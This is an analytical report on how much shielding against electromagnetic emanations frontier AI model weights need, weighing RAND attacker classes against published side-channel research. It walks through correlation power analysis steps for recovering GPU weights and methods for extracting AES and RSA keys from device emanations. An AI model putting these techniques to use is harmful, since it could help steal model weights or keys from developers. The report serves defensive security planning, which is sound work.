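# How much protection against electromagnetic emanations frontier AI model weights warrant

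## Model weights, theft routes and compromising emanations

Computers give off radio waves, sound and small fluctuations in their power draw while they work, and some of these signals carry traces of the data inside. NATO governments have worried about this since about 1960, mainly for machines that handle classified documents. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now own trained models that a foreign state might want as badly as classified documents, and they have to decide how much to spend on preventing these signals from leaking them. The decision is difficult because a state has many other ways to steal a model, such as breaking into a network, recruiting an employee, or tampering with a component before it reaches the building.

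### What weights are and where they lie open

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model produces good output, and the model's abilities depend on them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organization RAND, supplied most of the field's vocabulary. It puts the weights of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the best of its time, at terabytes of storage. A trillion weights of one byte each take up one terabyte.

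The weight file is worth stealing because it contains the result of everything that went into training the model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. A thief avoids that expense and needs only computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together. RAND estimated the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights themselves. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), states that a stolen weight file gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability". The adversary can run the model and retrain it for new purposes without doing any research, and the developer's monitoring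 and usage limits no longer apply. The developer also cannot undo the loss. By mid-2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked permanently.

The incentive to steal model weights may be growing. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft from a nonprofit task force that includes security engineers from the AI companies, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) consider a developer that is close to automating its own AI research. They expect the value of its frontier model to come less from paying customers and more from the research it does inside the company, and a state that copied the model could use it for the same research.

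Model weights are easier to protect because they are large. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls them "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorize a terabyte or read it out over the telephone, and because such a large file is hard to move out unnoticed. A training method, by contrast, can leak in casual conversation.

A developer can encrypt the weights on disk and on the cables between machines, so that an intruder who copies the file can't use it without the key. But encryption does not protect them during computation, when the hardware multiplies the user's input by the weights to produce an answer. A paper on confidential inference from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, states that this computation needs full access to the inputs, outputs and weights.

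Thiergart and colleagues try to minimize where the weights are exposed. In their design, the weights arrive encrypted at the accelerator (the specialized chip, usually a GPU, that does the arithmetic). Only the accelerator can decrypt them, and it encrypts everything again before the host computer can read it. The weights are still unencrypted in the accelerator's memory and compute cores. Hardware on the market exposes more. They point out in their draft that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the host's main processor to keep their memory isolated, and that commercial vendors exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

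An attacker who wants to capture the weights themselves therefore has to pick up emanations from the accelerators and the hardware right around them. A terabyte-scale model also exceeds the memory of any single current accelerator, so operators split it across several, and each chip emits traces of only its own share of the weights.

### How emanations carry data

NIST's glossary entry *compromising emanations* gives the US government's definition of the term as "unintentional signals that, if intercepted and analyzed, would disclose the information" that a piece of equipment handles. TEMPEST began as a classified American codename. ATIS's *TEMPEST* defines it as the investigation, study and control of such signals, but usage is loose. IEEE's *Tempest / Data Security* applies the name to both the eavesdropping and the standards against it, and includes acoustic as well as electromagnetic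 leaks. The official term for the defensive side is emission security, which NIST's *emission security* defines as all measures that deny outsiders what they could learn from these signals. This report uses "emanation protection" to mean the same thing, whether the measure is distance, metal shielding, power-line filters or a change to the computation.

A side-channel attack is the broader technique of measuring a physical effect of a computation, such as its radiation or power use, and inferring secret data from it.

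The physics is old and fairly well understood. When a digital circuit switches between 0 and 1 it emits a short pulse across a wide range of radio frequencies, and the pattern of pulses depends on the data. The Cambridge computer scientist Markus Kuhn, in *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations*, showed readable text from a laptop screen that he had picked up 10 meters away, through three plasterboard walls, with an omnidirectional antenna, a wideband receiver and a digital oscilloscope. He also wrote down what decides whether such an attempt succeeds. The eavesdropper's signal-to-noise ratio is

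SNR = (E × G_a × G_p) / (a_d × a_w × E_n × f_r)

where E is the strength of the leaking field at a reference distance, G_a the gain of the antenna and G_p the gain from signal processing. Below the line stand the losses from distance (a_d) and from walls (a_w), the background radio noise (E_n) and the noise of the receiver itself (f_r). A defender can lower E or raise a_d and a_w. The eavesdropper works on the two gains. Six small directional antennas in a group, about the size of a wardrobe door and less than half a meter deep, give roughly 16 decibels, and Kuhn notes that they would fit behind a window or inside a vehicle.

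Processing gain depends on repetition. If a signal repeats N times, the eavesdropper can align the recordings, called traces, and add them together. The signal grows faster than the random noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves by 10 × log10(N) decibels. A hundred repetitions yield 20 decibels, which in open space makes up for standing ten times farther away. Screens are almost ideal targets for this, because they redraw the same picture dozens of times a second and the eavesdropper needs to find only a few timing parameters. Kuhn used 12 frames, or 160 milliseconds, to recover text from a laptop. Weights also stay fixed from one query to the next, but the inputs change every time and an accelerator processes a great many weights at once, so the comparison with a screen is loose.

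Ordinary product approval is little evidence that equipment resists eavesdropping on its emanations. The civilian limits on radio interference that it applies exist to protect broadcast reception. Kuhn judged them entirely unsuited to stopping an eavesdropper, who can pick a quiet part of the spectrum and use signals far too weak to bother a radio listener.

### Three ways to use a signal

Discussions of emanations and AI tend to run together three operations that have little in common beyond the antenna.

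One way to steal a model's weights is to record the electromagnetic radiation from an accelerator while it runs the model, then work backwards from the traces to the weights. This needs no accomplice and no access to the network, but it does need a signal clean enough to tell one weight from another, for a very large number of weights.

Cryptographic keys are the obvious target because a 256-bit key can unlock an encrypted file of any size, so the attacker has to receive very little data by radio. Kuhn cites an experiment in which researchers reconstructed the secret parameters of an encryption module inside a closed server from signals received 5 meters away. The attacker still has to get the encrypted file by some other route.

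*Receiving a planted transmitter.* An attacker who has already planted malicious code or hardware can use it to send data out through a covert channel, a medium not designed for communication, and so avoid the monitored network. For example, the implant might vary a processor's load so that the machine's radiation encodes the data. IAPS lists covert channels, along with the main and management networks, as ways to move weights out of a data center. Strictly speaking, these signals are not compromising emanations, because they are intentional. But shielding weakens them too, so any estimate of its value should include them.

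### Attackers and security levels

RAND counted 38 routes to a model's weights, in nine categories, and side-channel attacks through leaked emanations are one of the 38. To say who could use which route, it ranked attackers by operational capacity. The scale starts with an amateur who has a few days and $1,000 (OC1), goes on to a lone professional with several weeks and $10,000 (OC2), and then to criminal syndicates and company insiders (OC3). The top two classes are states for the most part:

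- **OC4**, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions: comparable to 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations, who spend a year and up to $10 million on one operation, with a state's infrastructure and legal cover behind them. The top cyber nations can each mount more than 100 of these a year.
- **OC5**, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions: comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years and up to $1 billion and use access that their state has developed over decades. Only a handful of operations get this treatment.

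Each of the five security levels corresponds to a class of attacker. An SL4 system "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" (OC4). An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by OC5 attackers. The wording for SL5 is deliberately weaker, because in 2024 RAND considered that level out of reach for the time being. Both levels include some protection against emanations.

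An attacker's budget affects which route it chooses. Ten million dollars among 100 people is $100,000 each, which leaves little for custom radio equipment. But RAND also warns against estimating the cost of a state's attack as if the state were starting from nothing, since an agency that already owns the receivers and employs the analysts pays only the marginal cost of using them against a new building.

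### How long a theft takes

Whatever the channel, the time to move a file through it is

T = 8S / R

with T in seconds, S the size of the file in bytes and R the rate in bits per second. The 8 converts bytes to bits. The values below are arithmetic from this formula and describe no actual attack.

| What leaves | Rate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 1 bit/s | about 4 minutes |
| 1 terabyte of weights | 1 kbit/s | about 254 years |
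| 1 terabyte of weights | 1 Mbit/s | about 93 days |
| 1 terabyte of weights | 1 Gbit/s | about 2.2 hours |

An OC4 operation lasts a year by definition, so its channel would have to average about 254 kbit/s to bring out one terabyte. Over three years, the required rate falls to about 85 kbit/s. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a post from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the cost of components is no obstacle to limiting every path out of a server rack, except the monitored optical links, to on the order of kilobits per second. At 1 kbit/s, sending the weights would take centuries, but sending the key would take a quarter of a second.

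For a planted transmitter, R is the rate that remains after error correction and any pauses the implant makes to avoid detection. Several transmitters can combine their rates if they do not interfere with one another. For an eavesdropper who reads weights from unintended radiation, R is the rate at which the analysis yields correct bits, which can drop a hundredfold if each reading takes a hundred traces. A thief willing to accept a slightly worse model could halve S by rounding each weight from eight bits to four, provided the planted code can do the rounding before it transmits.

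One of the main defenses against network theft relies on the same formula. Thiergart and colleagues want a hardware cap on the data that can leave the machines with access to the weights, low enough that copying the model out would take impractically long. They acknowledge that the cap works only while the weights are much larger than the outputs the company needs. A cap on data sent through cables also would not limit what leaks through electromagnetic emanations.

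### The two positions

Security specialists disagree, partly along professional lines, about whether shielding against emanations is warranted. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts on protecting AI research methods, some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielded facilities were necessary or worth their cost, while those from the intelligence community mostly thought such measures essential against states. Research methods are far smaller than weights and leak more easily, so these views do not apply directly to weights, but the debate over weights is similar.

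One view is that emanations are a poor way to steal a terabyte-sized file, because an attacker able to collect them could get the file sooner through the network, an insider or a supplier. On this view, a developer would protect the weights better by spending the shielding money on defending those other routes.

The opposing view is that a facility built to resist the most capable states has to close every route, including emanations, because those states will look for any that remains open. Its defenders can cite RAND's warning that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another.

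## Recovering weights from the electromagnetic field of a GPU

Nearly every published attempt to read a model's weights from the hardware's radiation uses correlation power analysis, a statistical method from cryptography. Since the 1990s researchers have recovered secret keys from smart cards by measuring the power the cards draw while using those keys. A neural network may be open to a similar attack because it combines the same secret weights with new inputs on every run.

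### Correlation power analysis

A layer of a network mostly computes sums of the form w1·x1 + w2·x2 + ..., where each x is an input to the layer and each w is a weight. The hardware usually cannot do such a sum in one go. It keeps a running total in a register, a small store inside the processor, and overwrites the total as it adds more products:

s_j = s_(j-1) + w_j × x_j

Overwriting the register flips some of its bits, and each flip adds a little to the chip's radiation. The attack assumes that the signal grows with the number of flipped bits, which is the Hamming distance between the old and new totals.

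Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, were by their own account the first to recover weights from a GPU this way. The attacker has to know the inputs and the network's architecture, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the network on many different inputs and record a trace of each run.
2. Pick one unknown weight and list the values it could have. An 8-bit weight has 256.
3. For every candidate value and every input, work out the running total before and after the addition and count the bits that would flip.
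4. Compare those predictions with the signal at the moment of the addition, across all the traces. The measure is the correlation coefficient, ρ = cov(h, t) / (σ_h × σ_t), where h is the predicted number of flips and t the measured signal.
5. Rank the candidates by correlation. If the attack has worked, the true value has rank 0, meaning that no other candidate scored higher. The attacker then treats that weight as known and goes on to the next one in the sum.

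Suppose the running total is 4 (0100 in binary) and the attacker wants to know whether the next weight is 2 or 3. With inputs of 1, 2 and 3, a weight of 3 would bring the total to 7, 10 and 13, flipping 2, 3 and 2 bits. A weight of 2 would bring it to 6, 8 and 10, flipping 1, 2 and 3 bits. If the signal rises and then falls over the three runs, a weight of 3 is the better guess.

Three runs would be enough only if the chip were doing nothing else. A GPU runs its threads (parallel strands of a program) in groups of 32, called warps, and runs several warps at once in each of its streaming multiprocessors, the blocks of arithmetic hardware that make up the chip. Every thread flips bits, and the probe picks up the total. If an attacker predicts the flips of one thread, the flips of the others are noise. The number of traces needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the correlation,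 so if the noise cuts the correlation to a tenth, the attack needs about a hundred times as many traces.

Irregular timing also makes the attack harder. A GPU does not schedule its threads at fixed moments and its clock is unsteady, so the same addition appears at slightly different points in successive traces, and the attacker must first align the traces. The earliest attacks on neural networks targeted simple microcontrollers, which are much easier to attack because they carry out one instruction after another.

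### From architecture to weights

Several groups recovered network architectures from GPUs before anyone recovered a weight. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimeters of a graphics card's power cable. They could reconstruct the layers of networks as deep as ResNet101, a well-known image classifier, from the signal of one query. The power draw drops sharply whenever the GPU finishes one step and waits to start the next. These drops show where each step begins and ends, and a trained classifier identifies the step from the shape of its signal. They also found that the signal depends on the type of operation, not on the numbers involved.

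Liang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *CLAIRVOYANCE*, learned about models from a distance by picking up the far-field emanations of GPUs through obstacles. By 2026 the range had reached 6 meters, with a system described in *Peering Inside the Black Box* that worked through walls on five high-end consumer GPUs. It divided the signal into layers with 97.6 percent accuracy and estimated the layers' settings with 94.0 percent accuracy. The task is easier with a probe at the chip. Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, could distinguish 15 common image networks using a single trace.

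GPUs leak less about weights than results like these suggest. To recover an architecture, an attacker has to recognize operations that keep much of the chip busy at once, whereas telling two candidate weights apart may require detecting a single bit flip in one register. Still, an attacker has to know the architecture before extracting the weights, and these attacks can reveal it.

BarraCUDA attacked two small NVIDIA computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, which companies build into cameras, drones and robots. The researchers removed the heatsinks and placed a probe among the capacitors near the chip. They also needed an identical device of their own, so that they could change one weight at a time and see where the electromagnetic trace changed. They had to work out from NVIDIA's compiled code the order in which the chip adds the products of weights and inputs.

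On the Jetson Nano, whose network stored its weights as 16-bit numbers, the attack searched about 35,000 candidates per weight and needed up to 20 million traces, which took ten days to collect. On the Orin Nano, with 8-bit weights, it needed 300,000 traces on average and 3 million at most, which took one day to collect. Extracting each weight then took five or six minutes on a single graphics card. The paper reports recovering 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of the 16-bit network and 316 from the first layer of the 8-bit one.

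Horvath and colleagues attacked EfficientNet-B0, a network with 5.3 million parameters. At six minutes per parameter, extracting them all would take one graphics card about 60 years, or a thousand cards about three weeks. The researchers concluded that full extraction was beyond their own computing resources but within those of a well-funded company or a state.

### Kraken with a probe at the chip

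Data center GPUs do most of their AI work in Tensor Cores, units that multiply small matrices in one instruction. *BarraCUDA* had attacked only the older general-purpose cores. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Tensor Cores and then tried it from a distance on a language model. This work is the closest public research has come to the attack that worries AI developers.

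Their main idea was to turn some of the parallel noise into signal. The Tensor Core instruction in their test multiplied 16 different rows of inputs by the same weights, so 16 registers changed together and all 16 changes depended on the weight they were after. They predicted the flips in each register and added them up:

P = HD(old_1, new_1) + HD(old_2, new_2) + ... + HD(old_16, new_16)

where HD is the Hamming distance. This total matches the chip's real emissions better than the prediction for any one thread. They also used the fact that an image network applies the same weights to many parts of a picture, so that each weight leaks at several moments in a trace. In what they call a higher-order attack, they added the signal at two or three such moments, squared the result and compared it with the combined predictions.

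The near-field target was again a Jetson Orin Nano, at 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz, running a two-layer network with 8-bit weights. An infrared photograph of the silicon helped in choosing where to place the probe. The attack recovered all 288 weights of the first layer.

The number of traces this took is less clear, because the paper gives both 300,000 and 100,000 as the average for the warp-level attack, in consecutive sentences, without reconciling them. BarraCUDA's average for 8-bit weights is also 300,000, so the warp-level attack may need anywhere from a third as many traces to just as many, though its target is harder. A third figure, just over 10,000, comes from combining three moments in the attack on one particular weight, so it reflects a favorable case, not an average.

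Horvath and colleagues also chose inputs that made the attack easier. Each result in their setup depended on four 8-bit weights, so an attacker would otherwise have to guess all 32 bits at once. They set three of the four inputs to zero, which left one weight with 256 candidate values. They expect that an attack without this step would need more traces.

### Kraken at one meter

The far-field test used an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model whose weights Meta has published. The antenna and software-defined radio were commercial products. The researchers tuned the radio to 2,565 MHz, the card's standard clock frequency, on the theory that the clock acts like a radio carrier and the data modulates its strength. They placed the antenna 25 centimeters from the chip with the computer's glass panel removed in one setup, and 100 centimeters away with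 the glass in between in the other.

The researchers collected 2 million traces at 100 centimeters, 500 for each of 4,000 inputs, and averaged each set of 500. Each register result they targeted depended on eight 16-bit weights. They assumed they knew seven of these and searched for the eighth, which had 5,106 possible values because the model's first-layer weights fall in a limited range.

The paper shows results for three weights, one from each of the matrices that the model's attention mechanism uses. The attack ranked the true value first (rank 0) for one weight, but put 4 wrong values ahead of it for another and 11 for the last. Blind guessing would put the true value at about rank 2,550 on average, so the GPU was clearly leaking information about the weights. But an attacker can't see the true value's rank, and would have chosen a wrong value for two of the three weights. The paper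 presents the three as examples and gives no success rate over a larger set, which would better indicate how an attack on a whole layer might go.

A point 1 meter from the GPU may not be in the far field as physicists define it. Horvath and colleagues calculate that the far field begins about 1 centimeter away, using the formula 2D²/λ, where D is the 2.5-centimeter width of the chip and λ is the 12-centimeter wavelength. But they add that the chip may not be the part that radiates. If the whole card radiates, and it is around 30 centimeters long, the far field would begin about 1.5 meters away. Fields can fall off faster near the source than farther out, so results at 1 meter are an unreliable guide to results at 10 meters.

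### Scaling to a trillion weights

An attacker can use the same traces for many weights, so multiplying 2 million traces by a trillion weights overstates how many traces the attack needs. Every run of an ordinary network uses all its weights, so the recording contains some signal from each, provided the receiver covers the right part of the hardware. BarraCUDA collected its traces once and then used them to attack the weights one by one.

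The computation does grow with the number of weights. When the other seven weights in a sum are unknown, Kraken proposes holding their inputs fixed, so that together they contribute a constant. The attacker then has to guess both this constant, at most 32 bits, and the weight itself, about 12 bits, which gives up to about 44 bits, or 1.8 × 10^13 candidates, for one weight. The table compares this upper bound with the easier case from the experiment. It assumes 4,000 averaged traces, as in the far-field test, and a cluster of 100,000 accelerators that each check 10^12 candidate-trace pairs per second, far faster than BarraCUDA's software ran.

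| | Neighbors unknown, upper bound | Seven neighbors known |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per weight | 1.8 × 10^13 | 5,106 |
| Candidates for a trillion weights | 1.8 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^15 |
| Pairs to check | 7 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^19 |
| Time on the cluster | about 22,000 years | under 4 minutes |

The comparison shows that the computing power an attack requires is not a safe defense if someone finds a way to isolate single weights. Neither column describes a real attack, because a thief won't already have seven-eighths of the weights, and a cleverer search could probably do much better than the upper bound.

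It also rests on a number of traces that may be far too low for a deep model. In BarraCUDA, Horvath and colleagues expected that deeper layers would need no more traces than shallow ones. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), three of whom also co-wrote Kraken, later tested that expectation in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*. They simulated the leakage of each addition exactly and without noise, as if the attacker had a perfect receiver, and tried to recover whole trained networks.

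A perfect receiver needs fewer than ten traces to recover a key of the standard cipher AES. Obtaining a copy of an eight-layer image network that classified pictures as well as the original took about 5,000 traces. An 11-layer network took 20,000. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers, 200,000 traces were not enough. The 11-layer network and ResNet-18 each have roughly 10 million weights, so the difference in traces was due to depth. Qaiss and colleagues find that the required number of traces grows exponentially with the number of layers.

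This is partly because a classifier discards information as it reduces millions of possible pictures to a few categories, so the inputs to its deeper layers vary less and less. Correlation depends on that variation, because when an input hardly changes from run to run, wrong candidates for a weight predict nearly the same signal as the right one.

Rounding also makes the weights harder to recover. A 16-bit floating-point number has only about three decimal digits of precision, so when the running total is large, adding either of two slightly different products gives the same rounded result. For weights late in a long sum, the true value and the closest other possible value give identical totals for almost every input.

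These effects only partly protect the weights, because a thief does not need an exact copy. The recovered eight-layer network reached full accuracy after 5,000 traces, although even 150,000 traces did not recover every bit. Later rounding often removes small errors in the weights. Even a partial theft has some value, since the thief could keep the recovered early layers and retrain the rest with much less data.

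Noise makes the attack less accurate. To find a realistic noise level, Qaiss and colleagues adjusted their simulation until it reproduced the BarraCUDA results. This required supplying the correct earlier weights at each step, as BarraCUDA had done. At that noise level, with 12.24 million traces, the attack got 86 percent of the first layer's weights right and 76 percent of the second's. They then attacked a trained network instead of one with random weights, and let errors carry over from one weight to the next, as they would in a real theft. Accuracy fell to 34 percent in the first layer and below 2 percent in the second.

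It is uncertain how far this carries over to frontier models. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 96 layers. If the number of traces rose by only 25 percent per layer, it would grow by a factor of about 2 billion over that many layers. But nobody has measured the rate for a language model, whose deeper layers may keep more variety than those of a classifier with ten categories. Qaiss and colleagues also leave open whether models that compute with integers would be easier to attack.

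The computation for the ResNet-18 run took about 2,400 GPU-hours and cost more than $5,000 for some 11 million weights. At the same price per weight and with the same 200,000 traces, recovering a trillion weights would cost roughly $470 million. With 12 million traces, it would cost around $29 billion if cost rises in proportion. The most capable attackers RAND describes spend up to $1 billion on an operation, so they could afford the analysis only if their signal were close to noise-free, and the evidence suggests it might fail even then.

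### Obstacles in a data center

The method starts from known inputs, which an attacker may not have for a closed language model. An outsider can buy access and send prompts, but the first layer multiplies embeddings, lists of numbers that the model looks up for each token. Llama's embeddings are public, but a closed model's are among the weights the attacker is trying to steal, so the attacker would not know the first layer's inputs. If a company uses a model only for its own research, an outsider could not send it prompts at all.

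Fixed embeddings also undermine the 44-bit bound. An attacker can choose tokens but not the individual numbers inside an embedding, so it is hard to vary one input while holding the other seven constant. Horvath and colleagues suggest that an attacker at the chip might force some values with a laser, though they doubt this is practical, or might target the separate multiplications inside the Tensor Cores. Otherwise, the attacker would have to guess all eight 16-bit weights together, and searching 128 bits is infeasible. A developer who fine-tunes a public model with a small adapter is more vulnerable, because the attacker already knows the embeddings and most of the weights.

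Commercial services process many users' requests together in a batch. BarraCUDA's attack still worked when the batch grew from 1 to 16, with 500,000 traces sufficient instead of 300,000, and more inputs can help an attacker who knows them all. Kraken's far-field leakage tests used batches of one input repeated 32 or 128 times, which strengthens the signal. In a real service, the rest of the batch comes from other users, whose inputs add noise. Since the mix changes from one run to the next, the attacker also can't record 500 identical runs and average them.

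A thief using probes has to cover each streaming multiprocessor that handles weights of interest. For large GPUs, BarraCUDA suggests recording with several probes in parallel. Placing probes means opening the server, and Horvath and colleagues warn that removing the heatsink from even a consumer card could make it overheat and shut down. People in a data center would notice the tampering. An antenna avoids this, but it picks up every accelerator in range at once, and identical machines under the same load radiate at similar frequencies. The Kraken experiment used only one GPU. Its radio recorded 4 million samples per second from a chip running at 2,565 MHz, so each sample covered about 640 clock cycles.

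Operators split a frontier model across accelerators, so the attacker has to record enough of them to cover a full copy of the weights. The layers have to be recovered in order, because to predict the flips in one layer the attacker needs its inputs, which they calculate from the weights recovered in the layers before it. If the attacker can't record the accelerator that holds the tenth layer, they can't calculate the inputs to the eleventh.

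Distance hinders a thief outside the building much more than one using a probe up close. By Kuhn's averaging rule, an antenna 10 meters away in open air needs a hundred times as many traces as one at 1 meter, 200 million instead of 2 million. Collecting them would take 23 days if the machine made 100 usable runs a second. At 100 meters it would take about six years, not counting losses in walls, server cases and racks.

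### How far ahead states may be

Kraken calls its far-field attack a proof of concept and says that exploiting it is "not yet practical". It also says that metallic shielding would solve the far-field problem without any change to the computation. By the averaging rule, a shield that weakened the signal by 60 decibels would raise the number of traces needed a millionfold. Shielding helps less against a probe at the chip, because an attacker with free access to the hardware can get inside the shield. For that case, Kraken suggests measures such as shuffling the order of the multiplications, which slow the computation down.

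Those who favor strong protection reply that a university laboratory's results are a poor guide to what a state could do. RAND defines OC5 attackers as years ahead of public research, and governments have been ahead of it in this field before. The Dutch engineer Wim van Eck published the first open paper on reconstructing a screen's contents from its radiation in 1985, about 25 years after NATO governments had begun to worry about such leaks, so anyone judging the threat by the open literature in 1980 would have badly underestimated it.

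The reply is strongest where the obstacle is equipment or money. Kraken used an ordinary commercial antenna and radio, and a state could use better equipment, more of it, and for longer. In open air, an antenna with 16 decibels more gain would receive the signal as well from 6 meters as Kraken's would from 1 meter. Kuhn's window-sized group of antennas provides about that much more gain than a simple antenna. Qaiss and colleagues stopped at 200,000 traces for ResNet-18 partly because the run cost $5,000, which would not stop an intelligence service, and they think that more traces might have succeeded.

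But the trouble with deep networks remained even in simulations that assumed a noise-free receiver, and no real receiver can do better than that. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that a stronger signal and more traces are "unlikely to suffice" for full recovery in practice, and that attackers will need new techniques. A state might already have one. Academics are trying other approaches, including one that uses the radiation only to learn whether individual neurons are active, then calculates the weights from that. Secret research on such approaches could be well ahead, and published experiments cannot rule that out.

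The public record does not show the limit of what a state can do, and a developer would be unwise to treat "not yet practical" as a permanent assurance. But this does not mean that some state can read a frontier model from outside the building. The best public result at 1 meter is one correct weight out of three, with the neighboring weights given. Recovering a trillion weights would be far harder, even for an agency ten years ahead of public research. Anyone who claims that an agency can do it should be able to explain how it gets the inputs to a closed model's first layer, which a better antenna would not provide.

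## Emanations as a source of keys, adapters and other small secrets

A frontier model's size helps protect its weights, but not the 32-byte key that decrypts them. In their July 2026 RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it impractical to steal a full set of weights through a side channel. They think side channels are more feasible for stealing compact know-how, and particularly the keys and credentials that protect it.

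### An encrypted file and its key

Suppose a developer keeps an encrypted backup of its model at a second site. An attacker breaks into the storage network and copies the backup, a terabyte of data that is unreadable without the key. The key is in another building, inside a device that never exposes it to software, so the same intrusion can't reach it. The attacker therefore sets up a receiver near the machine that decrypts the weights and tries to work out the key from the machine's emanations.

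An attacker who steals a terabyte of encrypted weights through a network intrusion still needs the key, which the intrusion can't get. An antenna can't collect a terabyte, but it might collect the key, which is only 32 bytes. The two thefts can happen months apart, because the stolen file stays useful for as long as the model is worth having.

Having the file also makes the key easier to recover. Correlation power analysis needs known data, and the stolen file contains the same data the cipher will process when the developer's machine decrypts it. In some modes the cipher processes a counter instead, but the counter's starting value is usually stored unencrypted beside the file. Someone trying to read a closed model's weights does not have this advantage.

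The attacker can also use the file to check guesses, because only the right key decrypts the start of the file into a recognizable header. Narrowing the key down to a few million candidates is therefore enough, since a computer can try them all.

AES combines the key with the data in separate bytes, so the attacker can test the 256 candidates for each byte independently. For a 128-bit key, which has 16 bytes, that makes 4,096 candidates in total, rather than the roughly 3 × 10^38 possible keys.

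Emanations matter here only if the attacker has no easier way to get the key. The chance of a successful theft is

P(theft) = P(file) × P(key, given the file)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has a 20 percent chance of getting the file. An attacker who has the file then has a 30 percent chance of getting the key by ordinary means, or 35 percent if emanations are also available. Blocking emanations reduces the chance of losing both from 7 to 6 percent. If the developer protects the key better, so that the attacker's chance of getting it is 1 percent by ordinary means and 6 percent with emanations, blocking them reduces the chance of losing both from 1.2 to 0.2 percent. The reduction is one percentage point in both cases, but in the second, emanations account for most of the risk. This is why people trying to stop the most capable states care more about emanations than people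 still fixing basic network security.

### Private keys from laptops and phones

Public-key systems let anyone encrypt a message that only the holder of a private key can decrypt. In *Stealing Keys from PCs using a Radio*, Genkin, Pachmanov and colleagues (2015) used a consumer radio or a cheap USB receiver to recover private keys for two such systems, RSA and ElGamal, from laptops running the encryption program GnuPG. LEISec, the laboratory behind the experiment, reports a distance of 50 centimeters and a recording time of a few seconds.

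The attack used less than 100 kHz of bandwidth against processors that run at billions of cycles per second. A receiver this slow can't distinguish individual instructions, but the attack works without that because decryption with a private key is a long series of multiplications of very large numbers, each lasting many cycles. By choosing the message that the laptop decrypts, the attacker can make some of these multiplications give off a recognizably different signal.

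A year later, Genkin, Pachmanov and colleagues (2016), in *ECDH Key-Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Electromagnetic Attacks on PCs*, did the same to ECDH, a public-key method based on elliptic curves. They recovered the key within seconds, using a single chosen message, and this time the computer was in the next room, behind a wall.

These laptops resemble an engineer's workstation much more than a server in a data hall, where hundreds of machines radiate at once. The attacker also has to get the chosen message decrypted, which is easy if the victim's email program decrypts incoming mail automatically, but harder if a key server accepts requests only from the developer's own machines. But data centers also use private keys to identify machines to one another and to unlock other keys. These operations are slow, so they may be easier to attack from a distance than the fast cipher that decrypts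 the weights.

SC Magazine's *Tel Aviv team first to steal high-level PC crypto through a wall* quotes the researchers as saying that most adversaries would not go to the trouble of such an attack, given how insecure software is. This supports spending on software security first, but it applies less to an adversary who has already tried to attack the software and failed.

Phones are vulnerable too. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021), a survey, describes a 2012 experiment in which Kenworthy and Rohatgi attacked three mobile devices that they did not name. They recovered a full key from a single trace with a probe 3 meters away, while their attack on AES needed traces of 12,500 block operations. Like the laptops, these devices are more similar to what employees carry than to the equipment in a data hall.

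### AES keys from a distance

*Advanced Far Field EM Side-Channel Attack on AES* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports recovering a 128-bit AES key from 15 meters away with an average of 341 traces. The target was the nRF52832, a small Bluetooth chip with a 64 MHz processor. The paper compares this result with three earlier attacks on the same chip. Two of those averaged hundreds of recordings of the same encryption to make each trace, so the last column below gives the number of traces multiplied by the number of recordings per trace.

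| Attack | Distance | Traces | Recordings per trace | Total recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camurati and colleagues, statistical profile of the chip | 1 m | 52,000 | 500 | 26 million |
| Later statistical profile | 15 m | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5 million |
| Earlier neural network | 15 m | about 10,000 | 1 | about 10,000 |
| Wang and colleagues, neural network | 15 m | 341 | 1 | 341 |

The second attack also left up to about 8 million candidate keys to try. Between that attack and the last one, better analysis cut the number of recordings needed at 15 meters by a factor of almost 15,000, with the same receiving equipment. Wang and colleagues trained their networks on a chip of the same type whose key they knew, connected to the receiver by cable to get a clean signal. They then used the networks on the noisy signal from the victim chip. Correlation power analysis had not ranked the correct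 value first for any byte of the key, even with 10,000 of the clean traces. A developer who counts on an attack needing millions of traces could therefore lose that protection without any advance in antennas.

But the target is very unlike a server. The nRF52832 has its processor and Bluetooth transmitter on the same piece of silicon, so traces of the AES computation leak into the transmitter, which broadcasts them through its antenna along with the ordinary data. Server processors have no such transmitter. The chip is also slow. Wang and colleagues analyzed an 80-microsecond stretch of the signal, which covers the last round of AES and part of the round before it. A server processor can encrypt a whole block in less than a tenth of a microsecond.

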